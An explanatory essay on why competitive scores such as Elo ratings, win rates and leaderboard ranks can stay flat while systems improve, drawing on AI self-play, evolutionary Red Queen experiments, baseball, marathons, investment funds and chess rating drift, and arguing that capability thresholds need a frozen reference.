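# Why absolute capability gains can disappear in competitive and adversarial evaluations

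## Why a score against opponents can stay flat while everyone improves

Many tests of AI systems are contests. Chess programs play other chess programs. Two chatbots answer the same question and a person picks the better answer. Forecasting systems compete to predict events, and attacking systems try to break into software that other systems defend. Contests are useful when nobody can write down the correct answer or when the available exams have become too easy, since two systems can always play each other. But the result depends on both sides. A system that wins half its games this year and half its games next year may not have improved, or it may have improved a great deal alongside its opponents.

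A *relative score* depends on how well the other participants did. Win rates, ranks and ratings are relative scores. *Absolute capability* is what a system can do against a reference that stays the same from one date to the next. Even an absolute measure compares one thing with another. For example, a sprinter's time is relative to the second, and an exam mark is relative to the questions on the paper. These measures are absolute in the sense used here as long as the second and the questions stay fixed. A *frozen reference* is an opponent, task set or human result that evaluators keep unchanged so that they can compare later systems with it. A saved copy of last year's system is a frozen reference, but this year's field of rivals is not.

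### The Elo formula and its missing zero point

The usual way to turn many game results into one number per player is the Elo rating. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, worked on it in the 1950s, and the United States Chess Federation adopted it in 1960, as Levanzov recounts in *The origin and accuracy of ELO rating* (2026). A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

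$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point lead raises it to 0.76, and a 400-point lead raises it to 0.91, or odds of ten to one.

*Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) treats the Bradley–Terry model as the proper statistical form of Elo's method. In that model each player has a positive strength β, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of the two strengths:

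$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\beta_A}{\beta_A + \beta_B}$$

Substituting β = 10^(R/400) turns this into the Elo formula. One can fit the model to a whole archive of games at once, or adjust the ratings after every game by Elo's rule:

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

Here S_A is A's actual score, and K is a constant that limits how far one game can move a rating. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the rule as a step of stochastic gradient descent, in which each game moves the ratings towards values that would have made its result more probable. Hugging Face's *Self-Play*, a lesson in its reinforcement learning course, gives an example with K = 16. A player rated 2600 has an expected score of 0.849 against a player rated 2300. The favourite gains about 2 points for a win and loses about 14 for a defeat, and the opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the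 other direction.

Adding 200 to every rating in the pool leaves every difference, and so every expected score, unchanged. No set of results among these players could therefore favour the new ratings over the old. In the Bradley–Terry form, the shift multiplies every β by about 3.16, and the factor cancels from the fraction. Anyone fitting the model therefore has to choose the zero point by convention. A common choice, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, is to make the logarithms of the strengths sum to zero. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a tournament between artifacts that AI models build, uses a fit whose mean rating is always exactly 1000. If every artifact in a later tournament were far better, the same kind of fit would still give a mean of 1000. The game-by-game rule also fails to register improvement shared by the whole pool. When both players have the same K, the winner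 gains exactly as many points as the loser loses, so the total in a closed pool never changes.

The formula also assumes that one number can describe each player's strength. This assumption fails when results are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proved that Elo estimates then depend on who plays whom. A player's rating can therefore change because the schedule changed, even if no player got better or worse.

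### A worked example

Suppose two systems, A and B, are both rated 1500 and score 50% against each other. Over a year, each gains 200 points of real strength, and the evaluators have kept a copy of the old A.

| Match | Real strengths | Expected score of the first side |
|---|---|---|
| Old A against old B | 1500 and 1500 | 50% |
| New A against new B | 1700 and 1700 | 50% |
| New A against the saved copy of old A | 1700 and 1500 | 76% |

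If A and B play only each other, their published ratings stay around 1500 all year. The gain appears only in the last row. Without that row, "200 points of real strength" has no meaning, because the saved copy ties the new systems to the old scale.

*Self-play*, in which a system trains against copies of itself, produces this situation by design. In *PyTAG* (2024), agents that learned tabletop games by self-play won close to 50% of their games in most cases, and the win rate gave little insight into how they were improving. In Diamant, a game with a running score, the agents' points rose during training. In tic-tac-toe, the win rate fell to near zero as the agents got better, because competent players draw. When OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek, its researchers could not tell from the reward alone whether the agents were "improving evenly or have stagnated".

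Playing an agent against saved copies of itself can show whether it has improved. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) reports matches between the final version of each agent and earlier versions from the same training run, with 1,000 games for each pair. The final version easily beat the early versions, but won less often and drew more often against more recent ones. This is roughly what we would expect if the agent had improved throughout training.

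### Three ways for progress to disappear

**Both sides rise.** This is the case in the table, and the score can even fall. In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) had one language model play two roles. The proposer used a search engine to write hard questions with known answers, and the solver tried to answer them. The proposer was rewarded more when the solver failed. The solver's success rate rose at first, then dipped slightly because the questions were getting harder faster than the solver was improving. Over the same training, the model's average on seven fixed question-answering benchmarks rose from 41.5 to 49.5.

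Levanzov describes the human version in chess. Juniors in countries far from the main tournament circuit, such as Kazakhstan and Australia, play mostly one another. The whole group can improve while hardly anyone in it gains rating, and when these juniors reach a world championship it is often clear that they are underrated. (Levanzov is a chess arbiter as well as a mathematician, and offers this as an observation, without figures.)

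**Abilities bunch together.** Suppose three players have strengths of 1300, 1500 and 1700. The strongest scores 91% against the weakest. A few years later, the three are at 1900, 1950 and 2000 on the same scale. Everyone has improved by at least 300 points, but the strongest now scores only 64% against the weakest, and chance decides many more of the games. If published ratings are adjusted to keep the mean at 1500, the top player's rating drops from 1700 to 1550, which would look like a decline to anyone following it.

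**The zero point moves.** A player's rating can change even when no player's ability does. Suppose a leaderboard sets its mean to 1000 and has four entrants, rated 900, 1000, 1000 and 1100. The weakest leaves and is replaced by a newcomer 200 points stronger than the leader. This raises the mean by 100 points, so the operators subtract 100 from every rating to bring it back to 1000. The old leader's rating falls from 1100 to 1000, though its ability hasn't changed. If it had improved by 100 points in the meantime, its rating would still have fallen, to 1075. Chess ratings drift for related reasons when newcomers enter the pool with ratings that don't match their strength.

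If the rating scale's zero point has moved, a few unchanged entrants with known ratings are enough to correct for it. If both sides have improved or become closer in strength, results among current players may not show how they compare with the old level. Measuring the change then requires bringing back the old opponents or using a task that does not depend on opponents.

### When the score rises and ability does not

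A's score can also rise when A hasn't improved. Suppose A and B again start at 1500 each, and B loses 200 points while A stays the same. A now scores 76% against B, the same as if A had gained 200 points and B had stayed the same.

Something similar can happen in training. *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems* (2023) describes agents that learn to solve planning problems by trying to beat an earlier version of themselves. The training signal records only which version did better, not by how much. An agent trained this way can gradually get worse at the real task while getting better at beating itself. To guard against this, the new version competes with the old one on a fixed set of problems before replacing it.

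However, freezing the opponent does not solve the problem by itself if the system trains against it. Lu and colleagues also ran a control in which they froze the proposer and trained only the solver. The solver's success rate in the game rose sharply to nearly 0.9, and by that measure the control looked better than the full method. But the solver had learned that particular proposer's questions. Its benchmark average reached only 44.2, against 49.5 for the full method, and its scores on two of the benchmarks rose and then fell back.

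The choice of reference can also reverse a ranking. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compared several recipes for training agents to play a card game. The recipe that came first on all three measures against outside opponents placed 17.7th of 20 in the playoff. So anyone making a claim about absolute capability should always name the reference and say whether the system had met it in training.

### The Red Queen

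Biologists met this problem before computer scientists did. In 1973 the American evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen published *A New Evolutionary Law*, which the University of Oslo credits as the source of both the law of constant extinction and the Red Queen's hypothesis. Van Valen had found that within a given group of organisms, a lineage's chance of extinction hardly depended on how long it had already existed. This was odd, because if evolution keeps making species better adapted, older lineages should be less likely to die out. Van Valen proposed that much of a species' environment consists of other species, which are adapting too. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen tells Alice that in her country one must run as fast as one can just to stay in place. *The Red Queen Principle* (Heylighen, 1993) gives the example of trees in a forest,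 which keep growing taller to reach the light but on average still gather the same amount of sunlight.

Biologists can test this idea directly by bringing back old opponents. In a *time-shift experiment*, they expose hosts from one date to parasites from earlier and later dates. The logic set out in *Back to the future in a petri dish* is that of the frozen reference. If today's hosts do better than past hosts and worse than future hosts against one fixed population of parasites, the hosts have been adapting.

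In *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues tested parasites against hosts from different times. They used sediment from a Belgian pond, where water fleas and a bacterium that infects them had left dormant stages in layers going back as much as 39 years. They revived both and exposed each layer's fleas to parasites from the same layer, the earlier layer below and the later layer above. Parasites from the same layer infected 65% of the fleas, compared with 55% for parasites from the earlier layer and 57% for those from the later one. The parasites' ability to infect fleas of their own time showed no net change over the decades.

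The relative score stayed flat while the parasites adapted to the hosts of their time and lost that adaptation as the hosts changed. If the parasites had been getting steadily better at infection, the later ones should have infected the most fleas, and they did not. (This pattern was clear in the experiment with three parasite isolates per layer, but with a single isolate per layer the average effect was not significant.) However, the number of spores the parasite produced and the damage it did to the fleas' fertility did rise steadily from the oldest layer to the newest. A flat score is therefore compatible with shared improvement, stagnation, or repeated cycles of adaptation and loss, and telling these apart requires opponents from other dates or a different measurement.

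### Why warning levels need a fixed reference

This ambiguity matters in practice for people who track dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer promises to tighten its safeguards once its system breaks through current cyber defences in 75% of trials, and its success rate is 50%. If attack and defence then each gain 200 points, the rate stays at 50% and the promise doesn't take effect, though the system would now succeed 76% of the time against any organisation that still runs the old defences. The balance between attack and defence is the right measure for a target that upgrades at once, but hospitals and water companies often upgrade late. If the warning level is defined against defences that keep improving, the system can go on becoming more dangerous to them for years without reaching it.

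## The paradox of skill: when abilities even out, luck decides more

The *paradox of skill* is the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin's term for chance playing a larger part when competitors improve and their abilities become more similar. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he defines it as luck becoming more important as skill improves, and credits the idea to the Harvard palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. This definition omits the condition that competitors' abilities must also move closer together, which may or may not happen as they improve.

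*Dispersion and Alpha Conversion* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2020) gives the limiting case of two excellent tennis players with identical skill, whose match results look random despite their ability.

### Splitting the variance

Treat each result as the sum of skill and luck. If the two are independent, their variances add:

$$\text{Var(results)} = \text{Var(skill)} + \text{Var(luck)}$$

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The table compares two fields with the same amount of luck.

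| | Skill spread of 10 | Skill spread of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of skill | 100 | 16 |
| Variance of luck (spread of 5) | 25 | 25 |
| Variance of results | 125 | 41 |
| Share due to skill | 80% | 39% |
| Chance that the better of two random competitors finishes ahead | 85% | 71% |

(The last row assumes that skill and luck both follow a bell curve.) The calculation doesn't use the average, so the shares would be the same if the average had risen or fallen by 50 points between the first field and the second.

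The share due to skill also predicts how well results repeat. If everyone competed again with the same skill and fresh luck, the correlation between the two sets of results would be 0.80 in the first field and 0.39 in the second.

In games that end in a win or a loss, "luck" can mean two different things. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, separate them by adding two parameters to the Bradley–Terry model:

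$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\alpha}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha}{1+e^{-\beta(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here s is a player's score and α is the fraction of games that a coin toss decides, regardless of who is playing. The parameter β, the "depth of competition", is the number of skill levels between a typical pair of players. One level is a gap of about 174 Elo points, at which the better player wins 73% of the time. Jerdee and Newman estimated β at 0.68 for tournament Scrabble, 1.17 for online chess and 1.44 for professional tennis. In most sports and games they found little evidence that α is above zero, so upsets there happen mainly because the players are close in strength.

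The two kinds of luck affect a much stronger AI system differently. It will win nearly all its games against a field of similarly skilled systems, but it can't overcome random judging. If a judge picks at random in a fifth of comparisons, a system that deserves to win every one will still win only 90%.

### The .400 hitter

A baseball player's batting average is hits divided by at-bats, which are turns at the plate excluding walks and a few other cases. Major-league hitters have batted .400 or better over a season 13 times since 1901. Ted Williams was the last to do it, batting .406 in 1941.

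Andres's *Can Stephen Jay Gould's theory explain why there were no batting Triple Crowns* sets out Gould's explanation for the disappearance of extreme batting averages. Hitters were unlikely to have got worse, because players had become stronger and better trained, and teams recruited from a larger population. Nor did it seem that pitchers and fielders had improved more than hitters, since the league-wide average should then have fallen. It had stayed near .260, with a dip in the 1960s and a rise from the mid-1990s. The spread of averages, however, had narrowed. As Gould saw it, ordinary players had moved closer to the best ones, which removed the extreme averages at both ends.

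Every at-bat sets a batter against a pitcher, so a steady league average of .260 can't show whether either side improved. Showing that requires outside evidence, such as records in timed sports. *Comparing baseball players across eras via novel Full House Modeling* (2022) attempts an absolute comparison in another way. It estimates how many people each season's players came from and assumes that the most talented of them reached the major leagues. Standing out from a larger pool then counts for more, so modern players rank higher than they do under many other methods. The accuracy of the ranking depends on the estimate of the pool.

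Mauboussin estimated the effect of the narrowing in a talk that Advisor Perspectives reported. Williams's season was four standard deviations above the average, and he calculated that an equally exceptional hitter in 2011 would have batted .380, which is .026 lower. The statistician Jim Albert's figures show the standard deviation falling from .037 in the 1900s to .030 in the 1940s, and only to .029 by the 2010s. At four standard deviations, the fall since the 1940s lowers the batting average by only about .004. Most of the .026 drop must therefore have another source, such as a different league average or something particular to the two seasons.

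Albert's work is also the most serious test of Gould's account. *Batting Average as the Product of Two Rates* (Albert, 2026) splits the batting average into the contact rate, which is the share of at-bats that do not end in a strikeout, and the finishing rate, which is the share of the remaining at-bats that become hits. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the variance of the log batting average is the sum of the variances of the two log rates plus a covariance term. That term is negative when hitters who are good at making contact tend to be poor at finishing, and vice versa. Albert then subtracts the variance that chance alone would produce in a season of at-bats, using data on hitters with at least 300 at-bats.

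| Variance of the logarithm of batting average | 1900s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Contact skill | 0.0015 | 0.0071 |
| Finishing skill | 0.0109 | 0.0054 |
| Covariance term | +0.0007 | −0.0066 |
| **Total skill** | 0.0131 | 0.0059 |
| Chance | 0.0064 | 0.0063 |
| **Observed** | 0.0195 | 0.0122 |

The totals fit the paradox of skill closely. Chance contributed the same amount of variance in both decades while the variance of skill fell by more than half, so the share due to skill dropped from 67% to 48%. As a separate check, Albert correlated hitters' averages in consecutive seasons from 2004 to 2025 and found a median correlation of 0.44, close to the 48%.

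However, the rows above the total don't show hitters becoming more alike. The spread in contact skill grew more than fourfold. Finishing skill did converge, as Gould would have predicted, but the two changes roughly cancelled out. If the covariance had stayed at its 1900s level, the total for the 2010s would have been 0.0132, about where it started. The spread in batting averages narrowed mainly because hitters who rarely strike out came to hit fewer home runs. Albert (2026), in *Contact, Power, and Balls in Play*, attributes roughly three-quarters of the narrowing to this trade-off and calls Gould's account "incomplete". Albert dates the start of the trade-off to the 1920s, but the data do not explain it.

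The same thing could happen on an AI leaderboard that combines several abilities into one score. If some developers give up writing quality to gain coding ability and others do the reverse, the overall scores could move closer together while the gaps in coding grow. Someone tracking a dangerous ability should therefore look at the spread in that ability separately from the overall score.

### The marathon

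Marathons are timed, so their results show absolute gains directly. Mauboussin used the men's Olympic marathon to test Gould's idea. Luck matters less in marathons than in baseball, so improvement should make finishing times cluster more visibly. Between 1932 and 2008 the winning time fell by about 25 minutes, and the gap between first and twentieth place fell from about 40 minutes to 9.

The first of those gaps depends heavily on the size of the field. Only 20 men finished in 1932, so the man in twentieth place came last. Results from four Games give a fuller picture.

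| Year | Finishers | Winning time | Gap to 20th place | Gap to the median finisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 57 | 2:32:57 | 12:33 | 18:21 |
| 1932 | 20 | 2:31:36 | 39:15 | 14:26 |
| 2008 | 76 | 2:06:32 | 8:28 | 13:56 |
| 2024 | 71 | 2:06:26 | 3:43 | 5:30 |

In 1928, when the field was larger, the winner finished less than 13 minutes ahead of twentieth place. From 1932 to 2008, the winning time fell by 25 minutes, but the gap between the winner and the median finisher hardly changed. Both gaps did shrink by about 70% between 1928 and 2024, two years with fields closer in size.

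However, the winning times in 2008 and 2024 differ by only six seconds, while the gap between the winner and the median finisher fell by more than half. The organisers set a much faster qualifying time for 2024, which may explain much of the narrowing. The courses also differed, and the one in Paris was hilly. The marathon results are good evidence that runners improved, but weaker evidence that this improvement caused the finishing times to bunch together.

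### Investment funds

Investment results are also relative. A fund beats the market only if other investors fall behind it, so better analysis by everyone doesn't necessarily raise anyone's *excess return*, the return above a benchmark such as a stock index. In Outlook Business' *In investing there are many ways to fail*, Mauboussin notes that the standard deviation of excess returns among US mutual funds has declined fairly steadily since 1960, as we would expect if managers had become more alike in skill.

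The decline may have other causes. Mauboussin and Callahan report that the gap between the best and worst funds is wider when individual stocks' returns differ more from one another. If all stocks rose by the same amount, skill at picking them would make no difference. Funds that held portfolios closer to the index would also have more similar results, whatever their managers' skill.

The economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French tested how much of the spread in fund results is luck. Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance* describes how they compared real funds with simulated copies that had the same characteristics but no ability to beat the market. If some managers have that ability, the real funds should include more very high results than the copies. In *Luck versus Skill*, Cochrane and Moskowitz summarise the finding as a tiny amount of skill before fees and essentially none after.

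But managers can be skilled even when their excess returns are near zero. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research that found managers are skilled, but money flows into successful funds until the advantage disappears. Suppose a fund with $100 million beats its benchmark by 5% before fees, which takes $5 million out of the market. Investors notice, the fund grows to $1 billion, and its margin falls to 1%. It now takes out $10 million, twice as much as before, even though its excess return has fallen by four-fifths. The disagreement over whether managers are skilled is partly about whether "skill" means excess return or value extracted, which the fund's excess return can't settle.

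### Improvement does not have to narrow the field

The average and the spread can change independently. Valuentum, an investment-research firm, points out that results can also converge because competitors get worse. If nobody in a children's baseball league were strong enough to hit a home run, every player's total would be zero. Valuentum also notes an exception that Mauboussin concedes, which is that the variance of outcomes in professional basketball has grown as skill has improved. Andres offers another case that doesn't fit, the pitching Triple Crown, which a pitcher wins by leading the league in three main statistics in one season. It should have become rarer if pitchers had become closer in skill, but pitchers won it seven times in the 34 seasons before 1967 and ten times after that.

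Gould expected abilities in sport to even out because players approach the limits of the human body and teams draw on a larger pool of talent. AI systems face no bodily limit. Published methods and imitation do bring developers closer together, but a developer with a new training method can move well ahead, and a wave of small, cheap models can widen the range at the bottom. The spread between AI systems may therefore grow as they improve, so evaluators have to measure it instead of assuming that it narrows or widens.

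The spread of results also depends on who is competing. Jerdee and Newman note that a world-class chess tournament would show few levels of skill because every entrant is strong, even though chess as a whole has many. Similarly, a leaderboard that drops its weaker entrants will look more tightly bunched even if the remaining systems haven't changed. A test that is too easy also bunches scores together, so three systems that score 97%, 98% and 99% may differ widely in ways the questions can't reveal.

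### How to check a bunched field

The method Albert applied to hitters also works for AI systems. Evaluators first estimate the noise by running each system several times under the same conditions, calculating the variance of its scores across runs, and averaging these variances over the systems. Repeated runs on the same questions don't capture the luck of which questions were chosen, since a different set might have suited a system better or worse. If each system instead gets its own random draw of n questions from a large pool and answers a fraction p correctly, the variance due to chance is about p(1 − p)/n.

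Subtracting the variance due to chance from the observed variance in scores estimates how much the systems differ in skill. Suppose 40 systems each answer 500 questions. In the first year, they average 70% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The observed variance is 9, of which chance accounts for 4.2 and skill for the remaining 4.8, or 53%. A year later, the average is 80% and the standard deviation is 2 points. The observed variance is now 4, of which chance accounts for 3.2 and skill for only 0.8, or 20%. The average score has risen 10 points, but the order of the systems now depends mostly on chance.

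The remainder is uncertain. With 40 systems, an observed variance has a standard error of about 23%, so the second year's remainder of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.9 and could easily be zero. Evaluators should report this uncertainty each time. They should also keep the number of questions the same, because a longer test reduces the noise and makes skill appear to matter more.

In head-to-head games, the main cost of bunching is the number of games it takes to tell two systems apart. If the stronger system's expected score is 50% plus δ, detecting its lead takes roughly

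$$n \approx \frac{2}{\delta^2}$$

games. This gives an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level, if the games are independent and there are no draws.

| Elo gap | Expected score of the stronger system | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76% | 30 |
| 100 | 64% | 100 |
| 50 | 57% | 390 |
| 20 | 53% | 2,400 |
| 10 | 51% | 9,700 |

Halving the skill gap between two competitors roughly quadruples the number of games needed to tell them apart. Leaderboards with a fixed number of games will therefore produce more ties and more changes of leader by chance as competitors get closer in skill. The top bots in forecasting tournaments already have overlapping scores.

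Showing that a player has improved on its old self can take far fewer games than ranking it against its current rivals. In the earlier example of three players who ended at 1900, 1950 and 2000, neighbours are 50 points apart, so ranking two neighbours takes about 390 games. The middle player is 450 points stronger than it used to be, so about ten games against a saved copy of its old self would show the improvement.

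## Checking whether a rating scale has drifted: the evidence from chess

Nobody can save a copy of a human player, so chess historians cannot have today's grandmasters play those of 1972. They can compare ratings, and top ratings have risen. Howard (2026), in *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*, counts 35 players rated above 2700 in July 2026. In the early 1970s, only Bobby Fischer and Anatoly Karpov had ratings that high. Either many of today's leading players are as strong as Fischer and Karpov were, or ratings have inflated and 2700 now indicates less ability than it did then. Deflation would mean that a 2700 rating now indicates more ability.

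Regan, Macieja and Haworth point out in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* that people debating rating drift can mean different things, because a rating indicates both a place in the world ranking and a level of skill. If a 2700 rating once meant a challenger for the world title and now means a place in the top forty, it indicates a lower rank than before, whether or not the skill of players at that rating has changed. Only drift in the level of skill matters for comparing abilities across years.

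### How a pool gains and loses points

A game between players with the same K factor leaves their combined rating unchanged, so the average rating in a pool changes only when players enter or leave, when opponents have different K factors, or when the organisers' rules add or remove points. The scale has drifted if the same rating comes to represent a different level of ability. A change in the average is not enough to show this, because the average player may have become better or worse.

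**Newcomers' starting ratings.** Suppose ten equally strong players all have a rating of 1500 and K = 20. A newcomer of the same strength joins with a starting rating of 1300. The formula predicts a score of 24% for the newcomer, who actually scores 50% and so at first gains about 5 points a game, which the opponents lose. After enough games, all eleven have roughly the same rating, (10 × 1500 + 1300)/11, or 1482. If one player then retires and another such newcomer joins every year, the ratings keep falling toward 1300, even though the players are as strong as before.

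| Years elapsed | Typical rating in the pool | Strength of the players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1500 | unchanged |
| 1 | 1482 | unchanged |
| 5 | 1424 | unchanged |
| 10 | 1377 | unchanged |
| 20 | 1330 | unchanged |

The ratings sink towards 1300, the starting rating the organisers happened to choose for newcomers. If newcomers had started at 1700, the ratings would have climbed towards 1700.

A starting rating that was right at first can become inaccurate over time. *An Elo-based rating system for TopCoder SRM* (2019) describes how newcomers to TopCoder, a programming contest site, had become stronger over the years, partly because they could practise on past rounds. A constant starting rating of 1200 no longer suited them, so the proposed system raises it by a fixed amount each year.

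A player who enters at 1400, improves to 2000 and retires takes 600 points won from opponents out of the rating pool. A player who retires after a long decline leaves points behind. *The self-justifying Elo rating system* (2018) adds that the average rating of active players drifts whenever retiring players are rated systematically higher or lower than the rest.

**Fast-improving juniors and unequal K.** A junior who improves faster than their rating rises stays underrated and keeps taking points from opponents who have not got worse. FIDE, the International Chess Federation, gives new juniors K = 40 so that their ratings catch up sooner. In the example above, a newcomer with K = 40 gains 10 points a game while the opponent still loses 5, so the pool settles near 1490 in the first year instead of 1482, which roughly halves the deflation.

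However, the larger K doesn't help when two juniors play each other, because their game adds no points to the pool even if both have improved. Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, considers this the most likely weak spot in FIDE's current rules. Chess Scotland addresses this problem by giving points to both players when two equally rated juniors draw.

A rating floor can inflate the pool because a winner can gain points that a loser already at the minimum does not lose. FIDE instead removes players who drop below its floor from the list, and the floor mainly affects who gets in. Until 1993, men needed a rating of 2205 to enter. FIDE then lowered the threshold in steps to 1000, which admitted many young players early in their development.

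Rating rules and gifts of points can also shift ratings. Howard recounts that FIDE gave almost all women 100 extra points in 1987. Ratings can also become inflated in an isolated pool of players. In 1997 an American prisoner, Claude Bloodgood, reached 2789 and second place on the US list by playing many games against a small group of low-rated inmates. A writer who looked at the games estimated Bloodgood's real strength at 2300 at most.

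### Rating the moves instead of the results

A player's rating depends on their opponents' ratings, which depend in turn on the ratings of their own opponents. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) avoids this circularity by rating players on the quality of their moves, as measured by a chess engine, regardless of who won.

The engine was Rybka 3, which topped a leading computer rating list from 2007 to 2010. In each position it scored up to 50 legal moves, looking 13 half-moves ahead. A 2006 study by Guid and Bratko had compared the move played only with an engine's top choice. Regan and Haworth wanted scores for all the alternatives because they determine how hard the choice is. Most players will find a move that stands out, but if five moves are about equally good, each should be played about a fifth of the time.

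The calculation has four steps.

*Scale the errors.* Masters' average errors are nearly twice as large when they are half a pawn ahead as when the position is level. It would be strange if they played only half as well with a small advantage, so Regan and Haworth took this as a sign that people judge differences in proportion to the overall advantage. They shrink the differences accordingly. If the best move is worth v₀ pawns to the player and move i is worth vᵢ, the scaled error is

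$$\delta_i = \int_{v_i}^{v_0} \frac{dz}{1+|z|}$$

Losing half a pawn from a level position gives an error of 0.41. Losing half a pawn when three pawns ahead gives 0.13.

*Turn errors into probabilities.* A model player chooses move i with probability pᵢ, where p₀ is the probability of the best move:

$$y_i = e^{-(\delta_i/s)^c}, \qquad p_i = p_0^{\,1/y_i}, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

The two fitted parameters describe the player's skill. A smaller *sensitivity* s means the player is better at telling slightly inferior moves from the best one. A larger *consistency* c means the player avoids clearly bad moves more reliably.

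To see what the parameters do, take a level position with only three legal moves. With the values that Regan and Haworth fitted to games from 2006–2009, the model gives these probabilities:

| Move | Player rated 2700 | Player rated 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| Best move | 67% | 59% |
| 0.1 pawns worse | 31% | 31% |
| 0.5 pawns worse | 2% | 10% |

The two players choose the small error equally often, but the weaker one makes the half-pawn mistake about five times as often.

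For each group of players with similar ratings, a program fits the parameters s and c by searching for the values that best reproduce how often the group played the best move, the second-best and so on. Regan and Haworth first tried maximum likelihood, the standard method, but it predicted the average error badly, so they switched to a fit based on percentiles of the predicted probabilities.

*Convert to Elo.* Regan and colleagues use s and c to calculate the error per move that the model player would make on one common set of positions. A straight line through the 2006–2009 groups then gives

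$$\text{IPR} = 3571 - 15413 \times \text{expected error per move}$$

where IPR is the Intrinsic Performance Rating and the error is in scaled pawns. A player who never departed from the engine's top choice would have an IPR of 3571. The official ratings enter only through that line, so the IPR of a group from the 1970s depends on its moves and not on the ratings of its time.

### What the moves showed about inflation

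Regan and Haworth analysed over 6,000 tournament games from three periods, choosing games in which both players had ratings close to the same round number, such as 2400. They skipped the first eight moves of each game, repetitions, and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. Each group still had at least 5,000 positions. The table gives the IPRs that Regan and colleagues later calculated from the fits to these positions.

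| Official rating | 1976–1979 | 1991–1994 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | – | 2659 | 2698 |
| 2600 | 2609 | 2609 | 2589 |
| 2500 | 2547 | 2537 | 2528 |
| 2400 | 2406 | 2406 | 2435 |
| 2300 | 2257 | 2248 | 2304 |
| 2200 | – | 2173 | 2192 |

If ratings had inflated, players in the earlier periods would have played better than later players with the same rating. Earlier players rated 2500 and 2600 did play better, by about 20 points, but those rated 2300 and 2400 played worse, by 30 to 55 points. Regan and Haworth concluded that there had been "little or no" inflation and, if anything, some deflation. They had not yet calculated confidence intervals, so the data can't exclude a drift of a few tens of points in either direction. However, the data do rule out the popular idea that a 2600 player of the 1970s would deserve a much higher rating today.

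Regan and colleagues added three tests. In the first, they counted players rated at least 2203 and found that the number had grown along a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve biologists use for animal populations with limited resources. The curve levels off at about 22,250 players, and there were already almost 21,000. They argued that growth in the number of players explained the increase without inflation. This is the weakest of the three tests, because a curve with three adjustable parameters could fit smooth growth whether or not the ratings had drifted.

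The tournament test is more direct. FIDE groups elite tournaments into categories by the players' average rating, and the researchers plotted the average error per move in each category from year to year. Inflation would make the errors in a category grow, but they mostly did not, and in tournaments averaging above 2650 they shrank, which suggests some deflation since 1990. The average error also depends on how sharp the games were, so it is a rougher measure than the IPR.

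The last test extends the IPR back to a time before ratings existed.

| Player or event | IPR |
|---|---|
| Howard Staunton, all major matches (1840s and 1850s) | 1940 |
| Paul Morphy, 59 most important games (mostly 1850s) | 2344 |
| Wilhelm Steinitz, 1871–1882 | 2320 |
| St Petersburg 1914, finals | 2575 |
| The Hague 1948 | 2639 |
| Linares 1993 | 2521 |
| Wijk aan Zee (Corus) 2006 | 2735 |
| Shanghai 2010 | 2831 |

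IPRs from single events are very noisy. Karpov's was 2569 at Linares in 1993 and 2917 there a year later, while Garry Kasparov's fell from 2813 to 2481. But the overall rise since Staunton's day is several hundred points, and other researchers have found the same trend with other methods. Nautilus' *Scientists analyzed 24000 chess matches to understand cognition* reports a study that measured players from all periods against the same benchmark and found that performance rose steadily through the twentieth century.

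### Deflation lower down the scale

Later studies found drift that Regan and Haworth's samples could barely have picked up. Voigt (2021), in *The Elo ratings*, used the engine Stockfish to check more than 300,000 games and calculated the average loss per move at each rating level. Between 1993 and 2004, players with a given rating played about equally well from year to year. After FIDE lowered the rating floor to 1600 in 2004, their errors began to shrink. By 2019, players at every rating level Voigt examined played better than players with the same rating had in 2000. Voigt's explanation, as in the worked example, is that young players enter with low ratings, improve, and take points from everyone else.

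Jeff Sonas, a statistician who has advised FIDE for many years, compared players' ratings with their results. A player with a 200-point advantage should score 76%, but in five years of rated games such players scored only 68%. At K = 20, a favourite scoring 68% loses about 16 points over ten such games. Players rated 1000 should have scored 8% against players rated 1400, but scored 19%. Between 1000 and 2000, Sonas found that differences in performance were only about 60% of the differences in rating, and the gap between ratings and results had been widening for 15 years.

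These results show that the ratings were too spread out, but they do not show deflation on their own, because the games would look the same whether the 1000s were underrated or the 2000s overrated. Some shortfall is also normal, since ratings contain random error and large gaps tend to be partly luck. Finding the direction of the drift requires knowing where the rating points went.

Sonas traced them to the formula for first ratings. From 2010 to 2013, almost half of new players started between 1600 and 1899, and the points gained by those who started very low roughly offset the points lost by those who started very high. From 2015 onwards, the most common starting ratings were between 1000 and 1199. Players who started in that range gained the most points in their first 15 games, and there were no longer enough overrated newcomers to offset those gains. Players who lost points to these newcomers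 became slightly underrated and took points from their next opponents, so the effect spread up the rating list.

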